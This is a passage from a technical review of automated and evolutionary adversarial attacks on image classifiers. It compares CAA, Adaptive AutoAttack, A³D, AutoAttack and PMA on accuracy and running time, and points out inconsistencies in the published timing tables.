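| ImageNet, adversarial training, 4/255 | 40.03% | 38.30% | 38.21% |

On the first three networks, CAA caused only 7 to 18 more misclassifications per 10,000 images than AutoAttack, so its main advantage there was needing a sixth as many gradient evaluations. The ImageNet gain of 1.8 points is larger but less certain, because Mao and colleagues report using 1,000 test images, and exactly 1,000 images can't produce a figure such as 38.21%.

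Chaining attacks accounts for part of CAA's strength. The best single attack reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 50.12%. Three attacks that each started from the original image reduced it to 49.58%, and the chained sequence reduced it to 49.18%.

Searching again for each network gained less than 0.2 points over reusing the first sequence, so one search can serve many networks. The searches also found similar sequences, which almost always started with a multi-targeted attack. The exception was MNIST, where the search put 250 steps of SPSA, a gradient-free attack, between two multi-targeted attacks. This fits the evidence that gradient attacks miss many adversarial examples on adversarially trained MNIST networks.

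Mao and colleagues also compared NSGA-II with other optimisers. NSGA-II's sequence reduced accuracy to 49.18% after three GPU-days of searching (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Bayesian optimisation reached 50.02% and reinforcement learning 51.44%, each after five GPU-days. Random search reached 52.09%, but it tried only 100 sequences in eight hours, a ninth of NSGA-II's search time.

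Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, targeted unfamiliar defences instead. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, can also modify its copy of the network before attacking, either by removing a layer or by replacing a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The attacks run independently, and the tool returns the first success.

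The search isn't evolutionary. It builds the sequence one attack at a time:

1. A statistical model proposes 64 attacks one after another, learning from each result, and the tool tests each attack on 100 images.
2. The best 16 go on to a test with 200 images, and the best four of those to a test with 400.
3. The winner takes the next place in the sequence.
4. The tool repeats the process using only images that the sequence so far has failed to flip, until it has three attacks.

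On five adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench at the time, this tool lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack, and on one of them it lowered accuracy by 0.02 points less. The attacks it found ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, but finding them took 565 to 761 minutes per network, which was always more than the time saved in one evaluation of 10,000 images.

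The gains were much larger on other kinds of defence. For 10 of the 24 defences, the tool lowered robust accuracy by at least three points more than AutoAttack. The largest difference was on a defence that rejects suspicious images. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 77.64%, while a sequence of eight attacks found by the search reduced it to 26.87%. AutoAttack has no attack designed to get past a detector, so searching a wider choice of attacks could improve on it by more.

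In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences by hand and concluded that attacks adapted to a defence cannot be automated. Yao and colleagues later showed that software can choose and combine known attack components well, but they agree that inventing new kinds of attack still needs an expert.

### Twelve numbers for three attacks

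Sun and colleagues built A³D on both of these methods, using magnitudes and step counts as in CAA and a choice of loss functions like that of Yao and colleagues. A³D writes a sequence of up to three attacks as a list of twelve whole numbers, four for each attack:

- Type: FGSM, PGD, PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, a multi-targeted attack or one of two momentum variants.
- Loss: cross-entropy, the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, the correct class's output alone, or DLR. The last three can use either raw scores or probabilities, which makes seven options in total.
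- Magnitude: one of eight equal steps up to ε, so 1/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.
- Steps: one of eight values up to 50.

The best sequence that differential evolution found, with the options numbered in this order, is (4, 2, 8, 1), (4, 1, 8, 5), (6, 5, 8, 3). It consists of 6 steps of a multi-targeted attack with the margin loss, then 31 steps of the same attack with cross-entropy, then 19 steps of a momentum attack on the correct class's probability, all at 8/255.

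FGSM always takes one step and the Carlini-Wagner attack has its own loss, so some combinations are duplicates. Removing the duplicates leaves 1,912 settings per position and about seven billion sequences of three attacks. Each population search evaluates only around 100 of these sequences.

Local search, particle swarm optimisation and differential evolution minimise only robust accuracy. NSGA-II and random search also factor in a sequence's running time, and at the end Sun and colleagues choose the sequence with the lowest accuracy, breaking ties by running time.

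The five optimisers move through the space in different ways:

- Random search draws one population of sequences, scores them all and stops.
- Local search starts with one random sequence, changes some of its settings at random to produce neighbours, and moves to the best neighbour. It can also change the sequence's length.
- Particle swarm optimisation and differential evolution apply their usual formulas to the twelve numbers, with 20 sequences and five rounds.
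- NSGA-II, also with 20 sequences and five rounds, exchanges settings between two parents and alters some at random.

Particle swarms and differential evolution do arithmetic on the numbers that encode the attack settings, which makes sense only for some settings. Averaging magnitudes of 4/255 and 8/255 gives 6/255, a reasonable compromise. But averaging type 2 (PGD) and type 4 (the multi-targeted attack) gives type 3 (the Carlini-Wagner attack), which is no more a compromise between them than any other type. These optimisers therefore choose the type and loss almost at random, while local search and NSGA-II can change a setting without treating its number as a quantity.

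### Accuracy and seconds on one CIFAR-10 network

Sun and colleagues searched for attack sequences on a ResNet-50 with PGD adversarial training. The table shows how the resulting sequences performed on 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, using one graphics card. Its step counts assume that a multi-targeted attack tries all nine wrong classes, as in CAA. The table lists the time to find a sequence separately from the time to run it.

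| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy | Seconds to run | GPU-days to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.6% | 1 | – |
| FGSM | 1 | 61.2% | 3 | – |
| PGD | 7 | 54.6% | 13 | – |
| Momentum attack | 50 | 53.2% | 73 | – |
| Local search | 57 | 53.4% | 82 | 0.30 |
| NSGA-II | 38 | 52.0% | 146 | 0.97 |
| Random search | 56 | 53.0% | 204 | 0.06 |
| Particle swarm | 209 | 52.2% | 359 | 0.24 |
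| Differential evolution | 352 | 50.8% | 459 | 0.15 |

Three of the searched sequences were poor value on this network. The momentum attack left lower accuracy than local search's sequence and ran faster. NSGA-II's sequence did the same to those from random search and the particle swarm. For the remaining attacks, each further point of accuracy takes longer to remove than the one before:

| Change of attack | Extra points removed | Extra seconds | Seconds per extra point |
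|---|---|---|---|
| None to FGSM | 28.4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| FGSM to 7-step PGD | 6.6 | 10 | 1.5 |
| PGD to momentum attack | 1.4 | 61 | 43 |
| Momentum attack to NSGA-II | 1.2 | 72 | 60 |
| NSGA-II to differential evolution | 1.2 | 313 | 261 |

Differential evolution's sequence took 385 seconds longer than the momentum attack and lowered accuracy by another 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 images. With 500 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The difference between two attacks has a smaller standard error because both ran on the same images, but a ranking that depends on a handful of images could still change on a different sample.

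The longer running times for differential evolution and the particle swarm come from their multi-targeted attacks. The times for NSGA-II and random search are harder to explain, because these two took 3.8 and 3.6 seconds per gradient step, while most of the attacks took between 1.3 and 1.8. At the momentum attack's speed, NSGA-II's 38 steps would take about 56 seconds instead of 146. Its sequence would then reduce accuracy more than the momentum attack and take less time, so the figure of 60 seconds per extra point may be an artefact of how the runs were timed.

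Finding a sequence took far longer than running it on 500 images. The search took 1.4 hours with random search, 3.6 hours with differential evolution and 23.3 hours with NSGA-II. NSGA-II's long search is surprising because it evaluated about as many sequences as differential evolution and favoured quick ones. The slow timings may have the same cause.

The search is more worthwhile the more often someone reuses its result. For a single evaluation on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, differential evolution would take 3.6 hours to search and about 2.5 hours to attack, while the momentum attack would finish in under half an hour. If an evaluator tests many networks, the search time per network soon becomes negligible, but the longer attack time recurs with every network.

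Sun and colleagues compared their sequences only with single attacks of at most 50 steps, not with AutoAttack, the standard evaluation. RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for what appears to be the same ResNet-50, which allows an indirect comparison. AutoAttack flips 43.4% of that network's correct answers on the full test set, and the sequence found by differential evolution flipped 43.3% on the 500 images. The search therefore seems only to have matched AutoAttack on this network.

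### Large gains on three unusual defences

Sun and colleagues also ran the sequences on seven other defended CIFAR-10 networks without searching again. On four of them, which used ordinary adversarial training or close variants, the sequence found by differential evolution lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 points (three to seven images) more than the best single attack did.

The other three networks gave very different results. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are variants of adversarial training that create their training perturbations in other ways, and Manifold Regularization adds a penalty during training. On these, the sequence lowered accuracy by 12 to 31 points more than the best single attack, which was 50 steps of PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss:

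| Network | Clean | Carlini-Wagner, 50 steps | NSGA-II | Particle swarm | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 92.0% | 50.6% | 56.2% | 49.6% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 90.6% | 62.0% | 65.8% | 63.0% | 36.6% |
| Manifold Regularization | 92.2% | 35.6% | – | – | 5.0% |

These gains are real, but they don't show that evolution finds attacks that standard tools miss, because the single attacks used for comparison were weak on the Feature Scatter network. Yao and colleagues measured that network's accuracy on the full test set as 36.74% under AutoAttack and 37.11% under their own searched attack. Differential evolution's 38.4% is no better than either.

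The sequences that Sun and colleagues found for perturbations with a limited total (l2) size help to explain the pattern. Every sequence in the next table contains a multi-targeted attack, but the loss differs:

| Optimiser and limit | Loss in the multi-targeted attack | Adversarial Interpolation | Manifold Regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution, l∞ | Margin, then cross-entropy | 36.6% | 5.0% |
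| Particle swarm, l∞ | Margin | 63.0% | – |
| NSGA-II, l2 | Cross-entropy | 51.2% | 26.2% |
| Particle swarm, l2 | DLR | 51.2% | 27.0% |
| Local search, l2 | DLR | 52.2% | 33.4% |
| Differential evolution, l2 | Margin | 66.6% | 70.8% |
| Random search, l2 | Margin | 66.8% | 69.6% |

Under each limit, the sequences whose multi-targeted attack used cross-entropy or DLR did far better than those that used only the margin loss. Differential evolution had the best result under the l∞ limit but one of the two worst under the l2 limit. The loss therefore explains the large gains better than the choice of optimiser, although a proper test would change only the loss. AutoAttack includes a targeted attack with the DLR loss, so it probably exposes the same weakness in all three networks.

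Among the single attacks on Adversarial Interpolation, 50 steps of the momentum attack left 71.4% accuracy, slightly more than the 70.6% left by seven steps of PGD. When many more steps don't help, the gradient is probably pointing in the wrong direction.

### The ImageNet ResNet-50

The searched sequences had a clearer advantage on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues reused them at 4/255 on 1,280 images and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with these results:

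| Attack | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 31 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 36.3% | 94 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 50 steps | 34.8% | 401 |
| Random search | 34.7% | 220 |
| Local search | 34.5% | 197 |
| NSGA-II | 32.9% | 149 |
| Particle swarm | 31.9% | 823 |
| Differential evolution | 31.8% | 1,058 |

The published caption gives these times in minutes, but seconds are more plausible, and only the ratios matter here. NSGA-II's sequence caused 24 more misclassifications than the 50-step Carlini-Wagner attack and took 37% of the time. Differential evolution caused 14 more than NSGA-II but took seven times as long. The particle swarm came within one image of differential evolution in less time.

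Part of NSGA-II's speed advantage probably comes from how the attacks ran. All five searched sequences took 38% to 49% of the time their step counts imply, possibly because they skipped images the network already misclassified and the single attacks did not. The network misclassified about 39% of the images before any attack. Skipping those would cut the Carlini-Wagner attack's time from 401 to about 243, still well above NSGA-II's 149.

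On the three other ImageNet networks with ordinary or fast adversarial training, NSGA-II's sequence also left accuracy 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the strongest single attack did. The study's remaining two networks had weaker defences, label smoothing and ensemble adversarial training. The Carlini-Wagner attack alone reduced both to below 1% accuracy, so a sequence could lower it by less than one more point.

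The ResNet-50 appears to be the same one that Djilani and colleagues attacked, so the sequence can be compared with a black-box attack. The sequence found by differential evolution flipped 47.5% of the images that the network had classified correctly, while Square Attack with 1,000 queries flipped 16.1%. Most of this difference comes from access to gradients. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack flipped 42.6% without any search, so the search added about five points. The two studies used different test images, but that is far from enough to explain a 31-point difference.

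### Whether the comparison of optimisers is fair

Random search had the smallest budget because its published procedure evaluates one population and stops, while the particle swarm, differential evolution and NSGA-II each continued for five generations. If random search also drew 20 sequences, it tried about a fifth as many as the others. Its search time of 0.06 GPU-days is consistent with 20 sequences at a little over four minutes each. Testing whether evolution helps would require random search to evaluate 100 sequences too. The comparison by Mao and colleagues has the same flaw.

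Only NSGA-II and random search took running time into account, so differential evolution could choose slow multi-targeted attacks. Differential evolution also has a fine-tuning step before selection, which the other methods lack and Sun and colleagues don't explain. They rank NSGA-II best under the l∞ limit and differential evolution best under the l2 limit. On the ResNet-50, neither method left the lowest accuracy under the limit where it was ranked best, so these rankings depend on how much weight running time is given.

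All the sequences came from searches on only the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. The results on the other networks therefore show how well those sequences transfer, not how well each optimiser would do if it searched on the network under attack. This matters most for the three unusual defences. If every option is equally likely, about 7% of random sequences contain a multi-targeted attack with cross-entropy, so a population of 20 has a 76% chance of including at least one. The search did little to favour such sequences, because the loss made little difference on the ResNet-50. Differential evolution happened to end with one, which produced gains of up to 31 points on networks that weren't used in the search.

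Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much each result depends on the random seed. Yao and colleagues ran their search three times and found a standard deviation below 0.2 points, but their search was more thorough, so we can't assume that A³D's five short generations are as stable. On the ResNet-50 with the l2 limit, searching for a sequence clearly helped, but the choice of optimiser hardly mattered. The best single attack left 61.6% accuracy, while the five optimisers left between 57.6% and 58.4%, a range of four images.

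### Evolution and language models that write attacks

CAA, Adaptive AutoAttack and A³D choose from attacks that people have written. More recent work uses large language models to write the attack. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with an evolutionary search over short programs. Each program is the part of a decision-based attack that proposes the next image to try, given the original image, the current adversarial image and random noise. The rest of the attack keeps the proposed image if the network still misclassifies it and it is closer to the original.

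The language model replaces the usual crossover and mutation operators. It writes a new program based on two existing ones for crossover and makes small changes to one program for mutation. Fitness is the average distance between the original images and the adversarial images that a program finds. Guo and colleagues report higher success rates and better efficiency than hand-written attacks on CIFAR-10, and estimate that the design takes one or two days instead of one or two months. The resulting attack needs only the network's chosen class, so it is a pixel search, although the search that designed it worked on programs.

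Evolutionary attack research now extends beyond images. Dong and colleagues cover searches over prompts, retrieved documents and the actions of AI agents, where useful gradients are often unavailable. They also describe memetic computing, which evolves a population and also improves its members locally, sometimes with gradients. In *Claudini* (2026), a language model wrote new white-box attack algorithms, but the targets were other language models.

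*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test for image classifiers. A language-model agent receives the code of a published defence and must produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to below half of the clean accuracy. A good adversarially trained network would stay above that threshold even under AutoAttack, so the benchmark measures whether agents can break faulty defences, not whether they can lower the accuracy of sound ones by a few more points.

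The best single agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences. It worked in four stages, and most failures came before any attack had started:

| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

A³D starts after the second stage, with a network that already provides gradients. The agents struggled mainly to reach that point with untidy research code, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. When a gradient pointed the wrong way, the agents never found the fix. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model.

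In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. These results come from models available in 2025 and probably understate what current models can do.

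## How running time grows with the model and the dataset

An attack's running time depends on the network, the images and the hardware as well as on the method. Counting passes through the network helps to separate these influences:

pixel search: time = images × queries × forward pass

gradient attack: time = images × steps × (restarts or targets) × (forward pass + backward pass)

A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so one gradient step takes about as long as three queries. An attack needs the gradient only for the image, so an implementation that skips the weight gradients can bring this closer to two. The number of steps in an attack sequence is the sum of the steps in its attacks, and searching for the sequence multiplies that total by the number of candidates.

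The formula leaves out the optimiser's own computation. This makes little difference for Square Attack, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that forward passes take up most of its running time. But the formula can underestimate the running time of full CMA-ES, which also has to update a very large covariance matrix.

Most attacks stop working on an image once the network misclassifies it. If an attack flips a share s of the images after q queries on average, and the limit is Q, then

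average queries per image = s × q + (1 − s) × Q

Running time also depends on how the attack handles batches, because a graphics card processes many images at once and they finish at different times. Suppose 15 images in a batch of 16 are misclassified after 100 queries and the last is still classified correctly after all 5,000. An implementation that keeps the whole batch running makes 80,000 forward passes. One that removes finished images makes 6,500, but the card is largely idle for most of the run because it handles a single image. Replacing finished images with new ones avoids both the wasted passes and the idle time.

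Adding GPUs shortens the total time for a dataset but not the time for one image, because each query in a random search depends on the result of the previous one. If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, 5,000 sequential queries take 50 seconds regardless of the number of GPUs.

### 5,000 queries against 100 gradient steps

Yatsura and colleagues ran Square Attack on an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255. They measured the model's accuracy at several points up to 5,000 queries, by which time it had fallen from 63.4% to 48.1%. If those measurements all come from a single run, the attack used about 4,050 queries per correctly classified image. The table compares this with 100 steps of PGD, using the time per step from Sun and colleagues, whose momentum attack took about 5.7 milliseconds per step for each image on a ResNet-50 with one older graphics card.

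| | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost per image, in forward passes | 5,000 | 300 |
| Average cost with early stopping | About 4,050 | 165 to 300 |
| Time per image | 7.7 seconds | 0.3 to 0.6 seconds |
| Time for 3,200 images | 6.8 hours | 17 to 30 minutes |

The 3,200 images are roughly how many of RobustBench's 5,000 the network classifies correctly. The lower figure for PGD assumes that it immediately makes the network misclassify as many images as the strongest known attacks do. Square Attack therefore takes 13 to 25 times as long as PGD. A newer card would shorten both times but should leave the ratio about the same.

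Robust networks take longer to attack mainly because the attack fails on more images and uses its full query limit on each. In this example, 76% of the correctly classified images withstood all 5,000 queries, and these images accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total queries. Successful attacks took roughly 600 to 1,500 queries each. Square Attack averaged 652 queries per success on an undefended ResNet-50 at the same perturbation budget, so successful attacks on the defended network were not necessarily much slower.

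Raising the query limit therefore adds more queries on a robust network. Doubling it to 10,000 would add as many as 3,800 queries per correctly classified image here, but almost none on a network where nearly every image is misclassified within the first thousand queries.

### Model size

Sun and colleagues ran the same attack sequences on three adversarially trained ImageNet networks from one research group. The next table gives the running times for differential evolution's sequence on 1,280 images, with parameter counts from Djilani and colleagues for the same architectures. The operations are multiply-adds in one forward pass on a 224 × 224 image. The figures in brackets are multiples of the ResNet-18 value.

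| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11.7 million | 25.6 million (2.2) | 68.9 million (5.9) |
| Operations per image | 1.8 billion | 4.1 billion (2.3) | 11.4 billion (6.3) |
| Clean pass | 28.5 s | 30.6 s (1.1) | 33.3 s (1.2) |
| Differential evolution, total | 362 s | 1,058 s (2.9) | 2,101 s (5.8) |
| Differential evolution, minus clean pass | 333 s | 1,028 s (3.1) | 2,067 s (6.2) |
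| Momentum attack, 50 steps, minus clean pass | 132 s | 366 s (2.8) | 702 s (5.3) |

The clean pass, which measures accuracy without any attack, takes only slightly longer on larger networks, so most of its time is probably spent loading and decoding the images. If the clean time is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the number of operations, the fixed part is about 28 seconds, and the forward passes take about 1 second on ResNet-18 and 6 seconds on WideResNet-50-2. By this estimate, one step of the momentum attack takes as long as 2.4 to 3 forward passes, close to the value of three in the formula.

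Excluding the clean pass, the sequence took 6.2 times as long on the largest network as on the smallest, which matches the growth in operations. But it took 3.1 times as long on ResNet-50 as on ResNet-18, although ResNet-50 needs only 2.3 times as many operations.

Part of the excess arises because an attack that skips misclassified images must process more images on the larger networks. ResNet-18 classified 623 of the 1,280 images correctly, ResNet-50 classified 776 and WideResNet-50-2 classified 848. The momentum attack seems to process every image, and its time grew more slowly, by factors of 2.8 and 5.3.

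The rest probably comes from the structure of ResNet-50, whose many small layers don't keep a graphics card fully busy. The CIFAR-10 results support this explanation. WideResNet-28-10 needs about four times as many operations as the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-50, but 50 steps of the momentum attack took only about a third longer on it.

Running time follows the number of operations much more closely within one family of networks. WideResNet-34-10 has five blocks in each stage and WideResNet-28-10 has four, so attacks on the deeper network should take about 25% longer. Sun and colleagues attacked both after training them with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights. The 50-step Carlini-Wagner attack took 23% longer on the deeper network, and differential evolution's sequence took 20% longer.

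Parameter counts happen to work about as well in the ImageNet table, but they are less reliable in general. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a larger image requires more computation but no additional parameters.

### Resolution, classes and surviving images

An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 picture, but a forward pass doesn't take 49 times as long, because ImageNet networks shrink the picture early. The first main stage of an ImageNet ResNet works on a grid of 56 × 56 positions, about three times as many as the 32 × 32 grid in its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Sun and colleagues found that a step of the momentum attack took about twice as long per image on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

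Running time is proportional to the number of images tested, but precision improves only with the square root of that number, so a run ten times as long gives a result about three times as precise. At an accuracy of around 60%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 images, 0.7 with 5,000 and 0.2 with 50,000.

The running time of a multi-targeted attack grows with the number of classes if it tries every wrong class, which takes nine attempts on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Evaluators avoid this by trying only a few of the wrong classes. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use nine on all three datasets. Sun and colleagues evidently limited the number too. Differential evolution's sequence took 324 seconds for 500 CIFAR-100 images on WideResNet-34-10, but with all 99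 targets it would take 3,682 gradient steps, or more than an hour.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so resolution can't explain differences in running time between them. The table gives Sun and colleagues' times in seconds for WideResNet-34-10 with AWP on 500 images. The last column is calculated after dividing each time by the clean-pass time for the same dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ratio | Ratio relative to clean pass |
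|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 1.26 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 21.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 50 steps | 120.7 | 56.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Local search | 161.2 | 57.3 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Particle swarm | 654.4 | 247.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Differential evolution | 946.0 | 323.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Random search | 360.5 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| NSGA-II | 241.3 | 40.7 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Attacks seem to take more than twice as long on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, but even the clean pass took 2.5 times as long. The likely cause is a difference in software or in how busy the graphics card was, since the images are the same size and CIFAR-100's 90 extra classes add only a tiny amount of work in the last layer. Dividing each attack's time by the clean pass time brings the two datasets within 20% of each other for five of the seven attacks.

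Some of the remaining difference may come from how many images are left to attack. Before any attack, the network classified 85.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly and 59.2% of the CIFAR-100 images, so a sequence that drops misclassified images attacks a smaller share of the dataset on CIFAR-100. The differential evolution sequence took 7.8 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times as long on CIFAR-100.

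### Errors in the published times

The sequences from random search and NSGA-II, which have 56 and 38 gradient steps, still differ by a factor of 2.3 or more, and their CIFAR-10 times look wrong. They took about 1.1 seconds per step on CIFAR-100, the same as the Carlini-Wagner attack, but 6.4 seconds per step on CIFAR-10, where the Carlini-Wagner attack took 2.4.

The CIFAR-100 results therefore represent NSGA-II's sequence more fairly. On all seven networks, it was faster than the 50-step Carlini-Wagner attack and left equal or lower accuracy. It took 12 to 41 seconds for 500 images, compared with 14 to 58 seconds for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

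Sun and colleagues' tables contain other errors that matter to anyone who reuses the times:

- The units are inconsistent. A clean pass over the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 takes 0.89 seconds in the table for l∞ attacks and 0.89 minutes in the table for l2 attacks. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tables also give minutes. Taken literally, differential evolution's sequence would need 35 hours for 1,280 ImageNet pictures on WideResNet-50-2, and classifying them without any attack would take over half an hour. Seconds are the only plausible unit.
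- The caption for the l∞ attacks on CIFAR-100 gives 100 images. The accuracies include values such as 59.2% and 33.6%, which 100 images can't produce. They are all multiples of 0.2%, as 500 images would give, and the description of the experiment also says 500.
- In the table for l2 attacks on CIFAR-100, local search and random search have identical accuracies and times for all seven networks. The two sequences contain different attacks, so at least one of the columns must be a copying error.

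The safest way to use these running times is to compare attacks on the same network and dataset by ratio, excluding the CIFAR-10 times for random search and NSGA-II.

### Input dimension and the number of queries

Image size also affects how many queries a pixel search needs. The loss's slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/√d of its slope along the gradient, where d is the number of colour values in the image. With well-chosen steps on a smooth loss, progress per step depends on the square of that fraction, so the search needs on the order of d times as many steps as a method that follows the gradient.

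The convergence bound for random search gives a more detailed picture. With the best step size, the number of steps needed to reach a given gradient size grows in proportion to A/B², where A limits the size of the updates and B measures their overlap with an arbitrary direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues derive both constants for squares of side h with independent signs. A is proportional to h² and B to h²/d, so

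steps needed ∝ d² / h²

If the squares keep the same side length in pixels as the image grows, the number of steps grows with the square of the dimension d, by a factor of about 2,400 from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. If they keep covering the same share of the image, their area h² grows in proportion to d, and the number of steps does too, by a factor of 49. Square Attack sets the size of its squares as a share of the image, so the second case applies. Both factors assume that the loss is equally smooth and starts equally far from its target on the two datasets. They also come from an upper bound, so real attacks can need far fewer steps.

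On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 73 queries at a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about one query for every 2,000 colour values. One reason it needed so few is that a crude perturbation is enough to fool an undefended network, so the search can stop long before it has found the right sign of the change for most colour values.

The other reason is that the difficulty of the search depends on the number of regions that need separate signs, not on the number of pixels. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies its colour values by 49 but adds no new content, and a square that covers the same share of the picture has much the same effect as before. About 20 squares with a side of 50 pixels cover an ImageNet picture, so with three colour channels the first stage of the search resembles a problem with about 60 variables. Tiling works on the same principle.

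Adversarial training reduces this advantage. The perturbations that still work need finer detail, and squares 3 pixels wide leave about 17,000 separate choices. This fits the slow progress of Square Attack on defended ImageNet networks, although no experiment has varied resolution while keeping the network and the images the same.

### How long AutoAttack takes

The standard version of AutoAttack runs APGD-CE for 100 steps, then targeted APGD and targeted FAB for 100 steps on each of nine classes, and finally Square Attack for 5,000 queries. An image on which all four attacks fail requires 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, equivalent to about 10,700 forward passes.

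*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports measured times for each part on a single sample. Its classifiers are unusual. They classify the weights of a small network fitted to each image, which makes every pass slow, and they had no adversarial training. The total of seven minutes per sample therefore says nothing about ordinary image classifiers, but the split between the four attacks is close to what the formula predicts:

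| Part of AutoAttack | Forward passes by the formula | Share | Measured seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 300 | 3% | 10 | 2% |
| Targeted APGD | 2,700 | 25% | 84 | 20% |
| Targeted FAB | 2,700 | 25% | 122 | 29% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 47% | 211 | 49% |

The only gradient-free part of the attack takes about half of the running time on an image that remains correctly classified throughout. When the network has usable gradients, this part causes very few misclassifications beyond those the other parts find.

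Xie and colleagues timed AutoAttack on an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer for ImageNet, and it took 22,328 seconds (6.2 hours) on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Their own attack, the probability margin attack (PMA), took 718 seconds with 100 gradient steps. AutoAttack therefore took 31 times as long, while the formula gives a ratio of 36 for a surviving image. Xie and colleagues count 4,900 steps for AutoAttack, and Mao and colleagues count 4,850. Those counts would predict a ratio of almost 50, but they may refer to a different version of AutoAttack.

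The timing table doesn't give the number of images. Xie and colleagues drew 10,000 for this comparison, which would mean 2.2 seconds per image, but nearly all the accuracies are multiples of 0.02%, which would fit a set of 5,000. Only about 17% of these images survived the attack. On the usual ImageNet test set, over two-thirds of the images that Swin-B classifies correctly survive AutoAttack, so the time per image would be considerably longer there.

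*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compared AutoAttack with BETA (best targeted attack) on leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. BETA tries each wrong class separately, maximises that class's lead over the correct one and keeps the best result. With 30 steps per class and one start, it was on average 5.11 times as fast as AutoAttack. The nine wrong classes take 270 gradient steps in total, so the formula gives a ratio of 13 for a surviving image. The measured ratio is probably lower because AutoAttack spends little time on images that its first attack flips.

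### Cheaper evaluations and a million images

The most effective way to save time so far has been a better loss function. PMA follows the gradient of

p_max − p_y

where p_y is the network's probability for the correct class and p_max is the highest probability for any other. This is the Carlini-Wagner margin with probabilities in place of raw scores. The first 25 steps work on only one of the two probabilities, and the other 75 on the difference.

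Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 adversarially trained models near the top of RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Accuracy under PMA was at most 0.4 points higher than under AutoAttack, and PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. They then added targeted APGD to make PMA+, which has no search or black-box component. On every model, accuracy was 0.02 to 0.15 points lower under PMA+ than under AutoAttack, and PMA+ took a quarter of AutoAttack's time.

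Further attacks added little. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, accuracy was at most 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. On the tenth, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network, it was 0.99 points lower.

These savings let Xie and colleagues attack the five leading ImageNet models with PMA on a much larger set, a million captioned web photographs they call CC1M. They estimated that AutoAttack would take months on this set. At 2.2 seconds per image, it would take 26 days for one network and over four months for all five, while PMA would take about 20 hours per network.

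The CC1M photographs have no ImageNet labels, so the test measures the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack. This share fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on CC1M, and the ranking of the models changed. The drop comes from the kind of images rather than their number, because many web photographs show nothing that fits an ImageNet class, and the model's original prediction is therefore often uncertain and easy to change. The smaller sample already gave values between 16.5% and 18.0% under PMA, with a standard error of about half a point. Using a million images reduces that error to 0.04 points but otherwise adds little to the sample's results.

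The choice of loss function mattered far more than the sample size. PGD with cross-entropy took slightly longer than PMA in the timing test, but it left the five models' accuracy on CC1M 3.6 to 11.9 points higher than PMA did.

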